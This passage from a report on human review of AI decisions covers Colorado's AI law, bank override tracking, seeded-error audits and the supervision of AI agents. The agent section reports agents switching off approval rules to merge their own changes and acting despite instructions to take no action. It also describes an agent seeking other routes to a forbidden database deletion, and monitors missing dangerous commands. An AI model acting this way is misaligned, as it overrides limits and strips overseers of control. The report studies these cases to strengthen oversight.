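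Only the attorney general can enforce the law, which gives individuals no new right to sue. If the attorney general considers a violation fixable, the organisation generally gets 60 days to fix it first, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires on 1 January 2030. Crenshaw reports that in October the attorney general's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber replied that such a promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

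### The court challenge

The attorney general can't enforce the law yet. The AI company xAI challenged the state's earlier AI law, and on 27 April the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended enforcement of that law and any replacement passed in the 2026 legislative session. The suspension lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules.

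If the attorney general's adoption of the rules on 19 November counts as final, xAI has until 17 December 2026. However, Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final, so the deadline may be later.

According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the order protects organisations from investigation and penalties for any alleged violation up to the 14th day after the ruling. If the court rules on 1 March 2027, for instance, the bank can't later be penalised for failing to send a notice that January.

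Waiting for the ruling before keeping records would still be unwise. The order covers only this law, and a rejected applicant can sue under discrimination law in the meantime. The bank would then have to explain in June a decision made in January, and a recruiter who wrote nothing down at the time can't give a reliable account of it.

### When disagreement becomes useful evidence

Colorado's rules give an organisation a reason to keep a record when a manager rejects an AI output, because a decision that departed from the output helps to show that the output didn't control it. In most workplaces, such a record has looked like a liability because the other side's lawyers could find it.

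However, the evidence is useful in only some cases. If the AI recommends an applicant and the manager rejects that person after a poor interview, the departure shows that the manager decided. But most rejected applicants will have had low scores, so the decisions to reject them match the AI's output. The employer might argue that it often departs from the tool for other applicants, but this is risky because the quoted phrase could refer only to the decision in dispute, not to the employer's decisions generally.

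Organisations may also create disagreements for show. A legal department might suggest that managers hire one person in ten from below the tool's recommended line so that the file contains some overrides. The hiring study described earlier suggests that this could be expensive. It would also be unfair, because people above the line would lose jobs to improve the employer's paperwork. Like the target for agreement that UnitedHealth allegedly set, a target for disagreement would apply regardless of the reviewer's reasons.

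An organisation can avoid the problem by recording the reviewer's judgement in every case, even when the reviewer agrees with the AI. A manager who writes "strong portfolio, but has never run a team, and this job is mostly that" before opening the score has shown independent thought, whatever the score is. The bank then doesn't need a particular number of overrides to show this.

Overruled rejections are more awkward because a record of one can both help and harm the organisation. Suppose a recruiter notes that the tool seems to mark down people with career gaps, many of them mothers, and the manager follows the ranking anyway. If the manager also studied the applications, the note may help the bank show that people thought about the decision. In a discrimination case, it would also show that the bank knew of a possible problem. Under the Colorado statute, using an AI tool is no defence to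 a discrimination claim, and the courts must divide fault between the developer and the organisation that used the tool. The bank also can't use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the developer.

The bank shouldn't discourage such notes. Before the next round of hiring, it should have someone compare the scores of people with and without career gaps and record the findings. A reply based on that comparison would be far more useful in court than the manager's assurance that the bank had considered the concern.

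### Bank capital rules

Banks have had to track overrides for much longer, because overrides can reduce the capital they must hold to absorb losses on their loans. Regulators allow some banks to calculate that capital from their own ratings of borrowers, so a bank whose staff raise ratings can hold less than its loans require. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, addresses this in chapter CRE36. The current version dates from 1 January 2023 and binds a bank only through national law.

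Where experts assign the ratings, CRE36 requires the bank to state when its officers may override the result, how far they may change it and who may do so. Where a model assigns them, the bank must monitor every case in which a person overrode the rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. It must also name the people responsible for approving overrides, identify overrides and "separately track their performance".

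The bank should therefore include the analyst's rerun of the $80,000 loan with lower revenue among the cases it monitors. Otherwise, anyone could get a better rating by adjusting the revenue figure, without appearing to override the model.

CRE36 also requires that when a bank combines a model's result with human judgement, the judgement must take account of relevant and material information that the model did not consider. This is close to the best test for trusting an override. The bank also needs written guidance on how to combine human judgement with model results. For corporate loans, the bank must produce a new rating when material information about the borrower comes to light, and someone who doesn't stand to benefit from the loan must assign or approve the rating. A bank may treat an $80,000 business loan as retail lending, which has lighter requirements, but the rules on overrides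 still apply.

The EU's version, Article 172 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, goes further. Banks must document each override and the person responsible, and must analyse how the loans turned out, including the results of each person's overrides. This is the only requirement discussed here that makes an organisation check whether particular people's overrides were good. But the bail study showed that even hundreds of cases may be too few to judge one person confidently.

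These rules also have a gap, because they cover the rating and not the decision to lend. If a reviewer objects to a 3% rating and the manager keeps it, the manager has not overridden the rating, so the bank need not include the objection in its figures. A bank could therefore comply fully with CRE36 without knowing how often its managers overrule its reviewers.

US supervisors' model risk guidance, discussed earlier, isn't binding. The 1997 credit-scoring bulletin is also guidance, and it covers what banks should report. In the table, "power" means what the person reviewing the output or decision must be able to do.

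### The four regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Reviewer's power | Record | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | A high-risk use in Annex III, such as hiring or scoring a person's credit | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | Automatic logs for at least six months; no explicit duty to log a disagreement | 2 December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Change the decision after considering all relevant data | No set form, but the organisation must be able to demonstrate real human involvement if it relies on it | 25 May 2018 |
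| Colorado SB 26-189 and its rules | An AI output that materially influences a decision about a person in a covered area; the rules presume influence if the decision-maker saw a score or similar output | Approve, modify or override the decision, in a review that the person can request after an adverse outcome | Evidence of compliance for at least three years; evidence of independent review if the organisation wants to rebut the presumption | 1 January 2027, with enforcement suspended until 14 days after the injunction ruling |
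| Basel CRE36 | A bank that uses its own ratings to calculate capital | Override a rating within written limits, with approval from named staff | Overrides, excluded variables and altered inputs, with separate tracking of how overrides perform | 1 January 2023 for the current version; national dates vary |

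## Measuring overrides and acting on the pattern

The Basel capital rules require banks to track how their overrides perform, but a bank first has to count them properly. The OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which also describes the three kinds of override reason, explains how to do this for a model with a cutoff score. The bank normally approves applicants above the cutoff and refuses those below it. The bulletin uses two rates:

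- The high-side override rate is the number of applicants above the cutoff whom the bank declined, divided by all applicants above the cutoff.
- The low-side override rate is the number of applicants below the cutoff whom the bank approved, divided by all applicants below the cutoff.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank for personal loans. Of the 6,000 who score above the cutoff, staff decline 300, so the high-side rate is 5%. Of the 4,000 who score below it, staff approve 200, so the low-side rate is also 5%.

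The bank should report both rates because people may be much more willing to override a model in one direction than in the other. The bail judges overrode recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release, and a combined rate would have hidden that. If an AI system gives recommendations without a score, the bank can calculate one override rate for recommendations to lend and another for recommendations to refuse.

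Some banks sent everyone in a band around the cutoff, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override count. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band, 210, as the cutoff. Suppose that 1,000 of the 4,000 applicants below 210 were in the band, and that they received 150 of the 200 approvals. Leaving them out would give a low-side rate of 50 ÷ 3,000, or 1.7%, and omit three quarters of the overrides. The banks had a point, since an analyst who is asked to decide a borderline case isn't really going against the model. But a bank most needs to know how good its analysts' judgement is in borderline cases, so it should at least report them separately.

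The OCC withdrew the bulletin on 17 April 2026 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC's handbook for bank examiners, *Retail Lending* (2021), gives the same two rates but counts a score exactly at the cutoff as above it.

### Why an override rate says little on its own

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to copy figures from firms' accounts into loan files. Anyone can check these outputs against the accounts, so each one is clearly right or wrong. Call the share of wrong outputs *e*, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject *c*, and the share of right outputs that they reject *f*. If every rejection leads to an override, the override rate is:

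*ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Two branches could have almost the same rate even though one reviews far better than the other. In this example, each branch handles 10,000 outputs a year, and 2% of them are wrong:

| | North branch | South branch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 200 |
| Share of wrong outputs rejected (*c*) | 50% | 10% |
| Share of right outputs rejected (*f*) | 1% | 1.8% |
| Errors caught | 100 | 20 |
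| Errors missed | 100 | 180 |
| Right outputs rejected | 98 | 176 |
| Override rate | 1.98% | 1.96% |
| Share of overrides that are right | 51% | 10% |

Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. If the North branch's rate fell to 1.5%, its reviewers might be catching half as many errors as before, or the model might be making half as many.

Real reviewers can have much higher values of *f*. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts on an AI system that rates teaching videos. If low agreement with the AI's rating counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and rejected 10% of correct ratings. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. If 20% of the AI's ratings were wrong, about half of these reviewers' rejections would be right. If only 2% were wrong, about 8% of their rejections would be right, even though the reviewers were just as skilled.

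*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends comparing a reviewer's override rate with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This reasoning holds only if the reviewer has handled enough outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who has handled 50 has a 36% chance of having seen no errors. After 500, a reviewer as good as those at the North branch would almost certainly have rejected at least one output.

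### Estimating how many errors reviewers catch

The bank can estimate how many overrides are right by checking a sample of them against the accounts. Missed errors are harder to count because they are scattered among about 9,800 approved outputs at each branch. If the bank audited a random 200 of these at each branch, it could expect to find two errors at the North branch and about four at the South branch, which is too small a difference to show that the South branch misses more.

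Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, are more efficient because each one tests the reviewer. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both kinds of check on an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. People verified the mistakes the system flagged, and the researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers to see how many it would find.

The bank can combine the results to estimate how many errors got through:

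total errors ≈ right overrides ÷ *c*

At the South branch, reviewers correctly overrode the AI 20 times. If they catch 10% of seeded errors, the AI made about 200 errors in all, so they missed about 180.

The number of seeded errors the bank needs depends on how precise the estimate must be. With *n* seeded errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

Estimating a catch rate near 50% with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires 96 seeded errors, or eight a month for a year. A margin of five points requires about 384. But 20 are usually enough to tell a good branch from a very poor one. Reviewers who catch half of all errors will nearly always find between six and 14 of the 20, while those who catch a tenth will nearly always find four or fewer.

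Judging individual reviewers takes longer because each one sees only some of the seeded errors. If three reviewers share the 96 errors equally, each person's catch rate has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a reviewer who caught 40% may be as good as one who caught 60%.

The bank should also mix in outputs that it has verified as right. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

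### Problems with seeded errors

Airport security has used this method for years. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) projects fictional guns and explosives onto X-ray images of passengers' real bags, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. Screeners who identify less than a target percentage of these images in a month must take remedial training. TSA may replace images that nearly everyone spots, and it reassesses those that screeners often miss to check whether the images are unrealistically difficult.

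The seeded errors have to resemble real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic. A screener who recognises a fake by its blurred edges may still miss a real gun. If the South branch's seeded errors were so easy to spot that reviewers caught 20% of them, the bank would estimate 80 missed real errors instead of 180.

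It's also easy to plant the wrong kinds of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI systems on them. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. People may do better, but the bank should test them on omissions too. Most testers are likely to change digits instead, because that's easier than removing a document. The departing customer's letter was an omission, since the model never received it.

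Seeding also changes how people review. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. Targets were rare, which makes people more likely to miss them. In one experiment with 81 students, adding planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.7% to 74.4%. The gain was clear for the letter that made up 80% of the planted targets (from 70.5% to 78.9%), but the gain for the other letter was small enough to be chance.

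So seeding may improve the review, which is a good reason to do it. But the measured catch rate will probably be higher than before seeding began, and it may not apply to errors unlike the planted ones. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people immediately when they miss a planted target. Searching for letters is much simpler than reading accounts, though, and it's uncertain how large the effect would be in an office.

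A seeded error can also do harm if it affects a real case. The bank should plant errors in copies of closed files, or have the software withdraw each one as soon as the reviewer decides. It must also exclude them from the override rate and from any data it uses to train the model.

Staff may resent being tested in secret, so the bank should tell them that it plants errors, but not which ones. *Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar test, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful.

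Someone has to collect the results. According to GAO, nearly 14% of airports submitted no results to TSA's national database in fiscal year 2013. GAO later noted that TSA issued new procedures in October 2016 and began sending its regions monthly reports of airports with missing data.

### Tracking results by reason

Most loan decisions have no answer that a reviewer can look up, so the bank has to wait and see who repays. It can do this for low-side overrides, because it made those loans, but not for high-side overrides, because of the unseen-outcome problem.

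Suppose the model gave the 200 applicants approved below the cutoff an average default risk of 12%. Staff approved 120 of them because of additional information and 80 on intuition:

| Reason | Loans | Defaults the model predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional information | 120 | 14 | 6 |
| Intuition | 80 | 10 | 12 |

The overrides based on additional information did much better than the model predicted, and chance is an unlikely explanation. Those based on intuition did slightly worse than predicted, which could easily be chance. The OCC's bulletin advised banks to phase out any overrides they couldn't show to be effective. By that standard, the bank should stop approving loans below the cutoff on intuition, even though it hasn't shown that these overrides do harm.

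The bank should also compare predicted and actual defaults on ordinary loans. If those loans defaulted half as often as predicted because the economy was strong, the six defaults would be much less impressive.

These results arrive slowly. The OCC noted that it normally takes 18 to 24 months to learn whether borrowers are creditworthy. By then the bank may have changed its policy, its staff or the model. Many banks had no dated log of events that could have affected the results, so the OCC recommended keeping one.

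### Comparing reviewers and groups of applicants

Data Protection Report (2019) summarises early ICO advice that monitoring should flag people who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. But a reviewer who handles only simple renewals will agree more often than one who gets the difficult files, so comparisons are fair only if the bank assigns similar cases at random. Even then, an unusual agreement rate is only a reason to read some of that reviewer's files. If those files reveal problems, the bank should be able to reopen the reviewer's other decisions, which the ICO's toolkit also recommends.

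Overrides can also introduce discrimination into a process that otherwise treats applicants with equal scores equally. Suppose half of the 4,000 applicants below the cutoff are women, and staff approve 120 of the men (6%) and 80 of the women (4%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 200 times, but the men may have had higher scores or more savings, which could explain it.

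The OCC's bulletin describes how examiners can investigate such a gap. They can compare men approved through overrides with women who had similar scores but were refused, and judge whether the women were equally well qualified. They can also compare women declined despite scoring above the cutoff with approved men who scored about the same.

Overrides can be unfair even when there is a good reason for each one. The bulletin warns about banks that help only some applicants improve their applications. If a loan officer phones mostly men to ask about other savings, mostly men will have "additional information" in their files. The bank should also compare how often staff ask each group for more evidence.

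### What review times can show

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for each decision. A very short time can show that a reviewer didn't read the material, as when someone approves a 12-page file in eight seconds. Longer times are much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking an AI agent's programming work, separates how thorough they felt, what they visibly checked, and whether they found and dealt with a seeded defect. Only finding and dealing with the defect shows that the review worked. How thorough reviewers felt is useful mainly for comparison with that result. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, because high confidence with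 low accuracy points to automation complacency.

### Overruled rejections that later proved right

When a manager overrules a reviewer's rejection and makes the loan, the bank finds out what happens with that borrower, which it can't do when it accepts the rejection.

Suppose reviewers rejected 40 loans last year that the model had each given a 3% risk of default, and managers overruled the reviewers and approved the loans. At that rate, about one firm would have defaulted, but five did. If the model's estimates had been right, the chance of five or more defaults would have been below 1%, so the reviewers had probably noticed a real risk that the model missed.

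A reviewer who objects to a loan is usually saying that the risk is too high, not that the firm will fail, so the 35 loans out of 40 that didn't default don't prove the reviewers wrong. The other five did default, a rate of 12.5%, which is well above the roughly 7% at which the $80,000 loan stops being worthwhile. The sample is small, and the true risk could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%, so the bank can't yet be sure that it should have refused these loans. But it has enough evidence to make managers justify the next such decision more carefully.

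These 40 cases probably make the reviewers look worse than they are, because managers are more likely to overrule weak objections than strong ones. Conditions such as paying in two stages may also have prevented some defaults.

### Deciding what to change

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most overrides prove right and have the same cause | The model has a fault or lacks information | Fix or retrain the model |
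| Reviewers miss most seeded errors, or most of their overrides prove wrong | They lack skill, time or evidence | Retrain them or change the review |
| Errors cluster in one type of case | The model doesn't suit those cases | Narrow its use |
| Reviewers still catch little after changes, and errors are rare, cheap and reversible | The review costs more than it saves | Drop the review of every case and audit a sample |

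Before replacing a scoring model, the bank should check whether it still ranks applicants correctly. In an example from the OCC's bulletin, a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30. If higher scorers are still safer than lower ones, the bank can raise the cutoff. If the scores no longer separate good borrowers from bad ones, the bank probably needs a new model, which the OCC said might take 12 to 24 months to develop and validate. The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how to fall back on manual work while developers fix a system.

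The bank shouldn't retrain a model on unchecked overrides. At the South branch, 176 of the 196 overrides would train the model to make mistakes.

Reviewer training should include cases known to be wrong, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. But if the cause is lack of time or fear of blame, the bank has to change the workload or how it treats objections instead.

Narrowing the model's use is often the quickest remedy. If 70 of the 100 errors that the North branch caught came from handwritten accounts, staff could copy those figures themselves and leave typed accounts to the model.

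Dropping the review is the most drastic response, but sometimes it makes sense. Suppose each check takes two minutes and costs $1.50, each caught error saves $500, and each wrong rejection costs $10 to sort out. For 10,000 outputs, the two branches' reviews are worth:

- North: 100 × $500 − 98 × $10 − $15,000 = $34,020
- South: 20 × $500 − 176 × $10 − $15,000 = −$6,760

The North branch should keep its review. The South branch should first try to make its review as good as the North's, since that would be worth more than dropping the review. If that fails, it could check a few hundred outputs thoroughly instead of glancing at all 10,000. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that sampling can catch more errors than approving every item at high volume, when the machine's actions are reversible and stay within set limits. This is plausible, but the paper has no trial of its own to support it.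 The bank must also check that the law doesn't require a person to review each case, and it should keep auditing, or nobody would notice if the model got worse.

The bank should try any change on a small group first, which *Retail Lending* describes as testing a "challenger" against the current "champion". If the bank retrains the model and the reviewers in the same week, it won't know which change affected the results.

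### Why a target for the override rate backfires

A manager who sees the South branch's 2% override rate might tell its reviewers to reach 5% to prove that they are paying attention. The reviewers could get there by rejecting another 304 outputs at random, but only about six of those would contain errors. An agreement target like the one UnitedHealth allegedly set pushes people to override less often.

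A maximum override rate does the most damage when the model breaks down. Suppose a faulty update raises the share of wrong outputs from 2% to 20%. The North branch's override rate should then rise to about 11%. If its reviewers aren't allowed to exceed 3%, they have to approve hundreds of outputs they would otherwise have rejected, and managers see a normal override rate.

The OCC's bulletin told banks to set maximum override rates, because too many overrides defeat the purpose of a scoring model. But it also told them to monitor the rates to see whether the model was missing something important, and it accepted temporary increases while a bank introduced a new system. A limit can therefore be used to prompt a review. When overrides pass 3%, someone at the bank should read a sample of them that week, while reviewers remain free to reject as many outputs as they think necessary.

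A target for catching seeded errors, like TSA's, is harder to meet by cheating, especially if the bank also counts wrong rejections. But reviewers whose jobs depend on it may learn to recognise the seeded errors instead of looking for real ones. The scoring also has to stay the same from year to year. In 2010, TSA staff took over from a contractor in running a different test of screeners' skills. The pass rate dipped, and TSA officials told GAO the new assessors had been less flexible in their scoring.

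## Reviewing AI agents that act before or between checks

A reviewer can hold a loan recommendation and judge it separately from the others, but an AI agent may act before anyone reviews its work, and its later steps may depend on earlier ones. If a coding agent finishes a change every ten minutes and the reviewer takes an hour to reject the first one, six more may already rely on it. The rejection may also arrive after the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. And a busy agent can produce far more approval requests in a day than a loan reviewer sees.

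People can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and take over when something goes wrong, or review the work afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners vary their oversight with the risk, their trust in the agent and the time they have. Products also combine these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

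### Approving each action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked permission before running commands or changing files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced a permission request with a plainly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

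An automated check, in which a separate AI model examines each action, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers were also not risking their own files, and developers may be more careful with real work. The check is less reliable in harder cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

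Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, describes the same decline in attention. The technology news site The Next Web (2026) quotes him as saying that people repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He was speaking from experience and gave no figures, but the fall from 17% to 5% fits his description.

Many people eventually turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving actions to monitoring them.

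That is plausible, but users interrupt for many reasons. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much. The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

### Taking over from an agent at Alibaba

In a randomised experiment in August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested letting customer service workers supervise an AI agent and take over from it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues published the results in May 2026 in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats, including chats from the two weeks before the agent's launch. For the 17 days after the launch, 302 workers had the agent and 345 did not.

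The agent handled only standardised inquiries, which made up 5.8% of all chats. Each of its chats was assigned to a worker, who was also answering other customers but could watch the chat on a separate screen and take over at any time. Two monitoring programs could also hand the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it. One looked for requests beyond the agent's abilities and the other for signs of frustration.

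In the chats that were simple enough for the agent, average duration fell by about 15% and customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. (The paper gives 16.8%, which is the change in log duration treated as a percentage. Durations here are converted to actual percentage changes.) The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be chance, but a more detailed hourly analysis found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

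The workers' other chats became slightly shorter, and ratings for them rose by 0.09 points, probably because workers switched away from those customers less often. Across all chats, duration fell by about 3%, but ratings and repeat contacts did not change significantly.

Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that workers without the agent had handled. They matched the chats on topic, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance, among other things.

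| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software handed over a request the agent couldn't handle | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| The software handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
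| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

After a technical failure, the worker usually took over early, when the customer was still fairly calm and had a question that needed an answer. Frustration alerts tended to come late, after an average of about seven exchanges with the agent, compared with about three before a technical handover.

Workers also put less effort into the chats with frustrated customers. After taking over, they sent about nine messages instead of ten and did less to seek information and offer solutions, though they showed just as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought these chats were beyond saving. Pay may have contributed, because Alibaba apparently paid a quality bonus for other chats but paid for this type by number alone.

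The comparison probably overstates the harm of a late takeover. Some customers who got angry with the agent would have got angry with a person too, but the researchers could match chats only on how they began. Early takeovers were also not assigned at random. A company could test the effect of timing by making the frustration alert more sensitive for half of its workers.

Better alerts would not prevent most of the fall in ratings, because roughly two thirds of it came from chats that nobody took over, if each drop is weighted by its share of chats. Those customers were no more likely to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the agent communicated. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate Alibaba experiment in which ratings rose on average when workers ran the chats themselves and could use, edit or ignore an AI's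 suggested messages.

Alibaba built the agent in May 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer agent would probably fail less often and might write replies customers like better, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. How hard it is to win back an already angry customer depends less on the model.

### When a rejected change goes ahead

Suppose the bank has promised that from Friday borrowers can choose their repayment date. A coding agent first converts all the repayment dates in the loan database to a new format. On Thursday the reviewer rejects this change because it moves some payments due on the 31st to the wrong day, which would make about 40 borrowers look late.

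The head of engineering, the decision owner, merges the change anyway (adds it to the software the bank uses) to meet the deadline, on the condition that the bank charges those 40 borrowers no late fees until someone fixes the fault on Tuesday. Meanwhile, the agent makes three more changes. It rewrites the reminder emails and the late-fee calculation to use the new dates, and changes the colour of a button.

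On Monday the team discovers that the fault affects 300 borrowers. If it withdraws only the date change, the emails and the fee calculation will depend on a date format that no longer exists. It has to withdraw those two changes first, then the date change. The button can stay. Withdrawing the code doesn't restore the original dates, so the team can recover them only if someone kept a copy. It also can't recall any reminders that told borrowers to pay on the wrong day.

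Before merging, the head of engineering should therefore have asked for a copy of the old dates and a tested way to restore them. The bank should also have held back anything it couldn't undo, including the reminder emails and any reports of late payment to credit agencies. Once it had sent an email based on the new dates, restoring the old ones would not fully undo the change.

The full form described earlier covers the objection, the decision and the condition. For an agent's work, the record also needs:

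- the exact version that the reviewer rejected and the exact version that went ahead
- every later step that relied on it, with new ones added as the agent makes them
- anything that has already left the system, such as emails, payments or deleted data, and when
- how to undo the change, in what order, and whether anyone has tested this
- whether a person or an agent made the decision, and which of them carried it out

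*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how easily that last item gets lost. Manji is the technical lead at a small London company that makes credit-analysis software, mostly with coding agents. Over two weeks in October 2026, people and coding agents made 263 changes to the main version, and all of them had the required approval from someone other than the author. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, without recording which.

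Agents should therefore have their own accounts. Amazon already does this, and according to The Next Web, its logs record that "this agent did this on behalf of Eric".

On 14 October an agent at Manji's company also merged a chain of seven changes, each built on another, in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the change below it, so six of the reviewer's approvals no longer matched what the agent merged. Tests on the altered versions began 8 to 11 minutes after the merges. They all passed, and an engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main version, so no harm resulted. Without that last check, any faulty changes would already have been in use by the time the tests failed.

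Conditions attached to an approval can also get lost. One of Manji's engineers approved two changes "with one precondition". The software counted these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in before the precondition was met. The head of engineering at the bank should therefore switch off late fees for the affected borrowers before merging, because a comment asking for this may have no effect.

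### When to stop the agent

Rejecting one action may not be enough, because the agent can look for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine describes an agent that fixates on deleting a database and looks for another route when told it lacks permission. Brandwine says that explaining why the action would do harm has worked much better. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach. At the bank, the reviewer should be able to say "don't change any stored dates" as well as "don't run this conversion".

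Claude Code's automated check lets the agent try something safer after a block, but it returns control to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A limit like this makes sense, although Anthropic gives no evidence for those particular numbers. The bank should also stop an agent when:

- its next steps would rely on a step that a reviewer has rejected
- it is about to do something irreversible that nobody has approved
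- it tries to change its own permissions, the approval rules or the logs

The last of these has happened. Manji found that agents had repeatedly switched off the approval rule, merged a single change, and switched the rule back on, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. They could do this because they were using an account that could change the rule. In an earlier incident, an agent merged two changes despite written instructions to do research and take no action. An agent may not follow a message telling it to stop, so a stop has to cut off its access.

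Stopping at the wrong moment can also do damage. If the agent is stopped after converting half of the loan dates, the bank's database has dates in two formats. The team should decide in advance where the agent can safely pause. Before pausing, the agent should finish or undo its current step, unless that step is the problem. On Thursday, the bank could have paused the emails and the fee calculation and let the agent keep working on the button.

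### Fewer approvals or a check on every step

The reason to check every step is that nobody knows in advance which one will go wrong. An attentive reviewer might have stopped the date conversion before anything relied on it. But the tester results suggest that few people stay attentive for long, and very few steps may need stopping. When Anthropic had its Claude model classify nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

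Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and eight of them are irreversible. Approving all 1,000 at 15 seconds each takes over four hours. Reviewing only the eight for ten minutes each takes 80 minutes and gives the reviewer time to find out what each one would do. But Claude classified the actions one at a time, so it could easily have counted the date conversion as reversible. The bank would also need to review the agent's plan, which would have shown the reminder emails.

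People seem to engage more with an agent's plans than with its individual requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests. But users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so these figures don't show that they catch more errors by reviewing plans.

Fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

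People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went too far. In a second group, a model let eight legitimate actions through and asked people about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so having fewer requests didn't help. A third group set rules in advance but mostly chose "ask me", and blocked only about 40%. However, sessions required little more than two minutes of decisions, which is too short for much fatigue to develop, and reducing fatigue is the main reason to ask less often.

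*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also points out that someone approving a step has to keep track of the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the current state of the work. For example, a reviewer can't judge a request to delete the old repayment dates without knowing whether a copy exists. The two engineers at Manji's company said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data, and added little when they only read it.

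AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, is a reasonable starting point. Agents may read data freely, minor changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. Fixed rules should determine each action's category, because misleading text could cause a language model to classify a dangerous action as safe. If nobody answers in time, the software should normally block the action.

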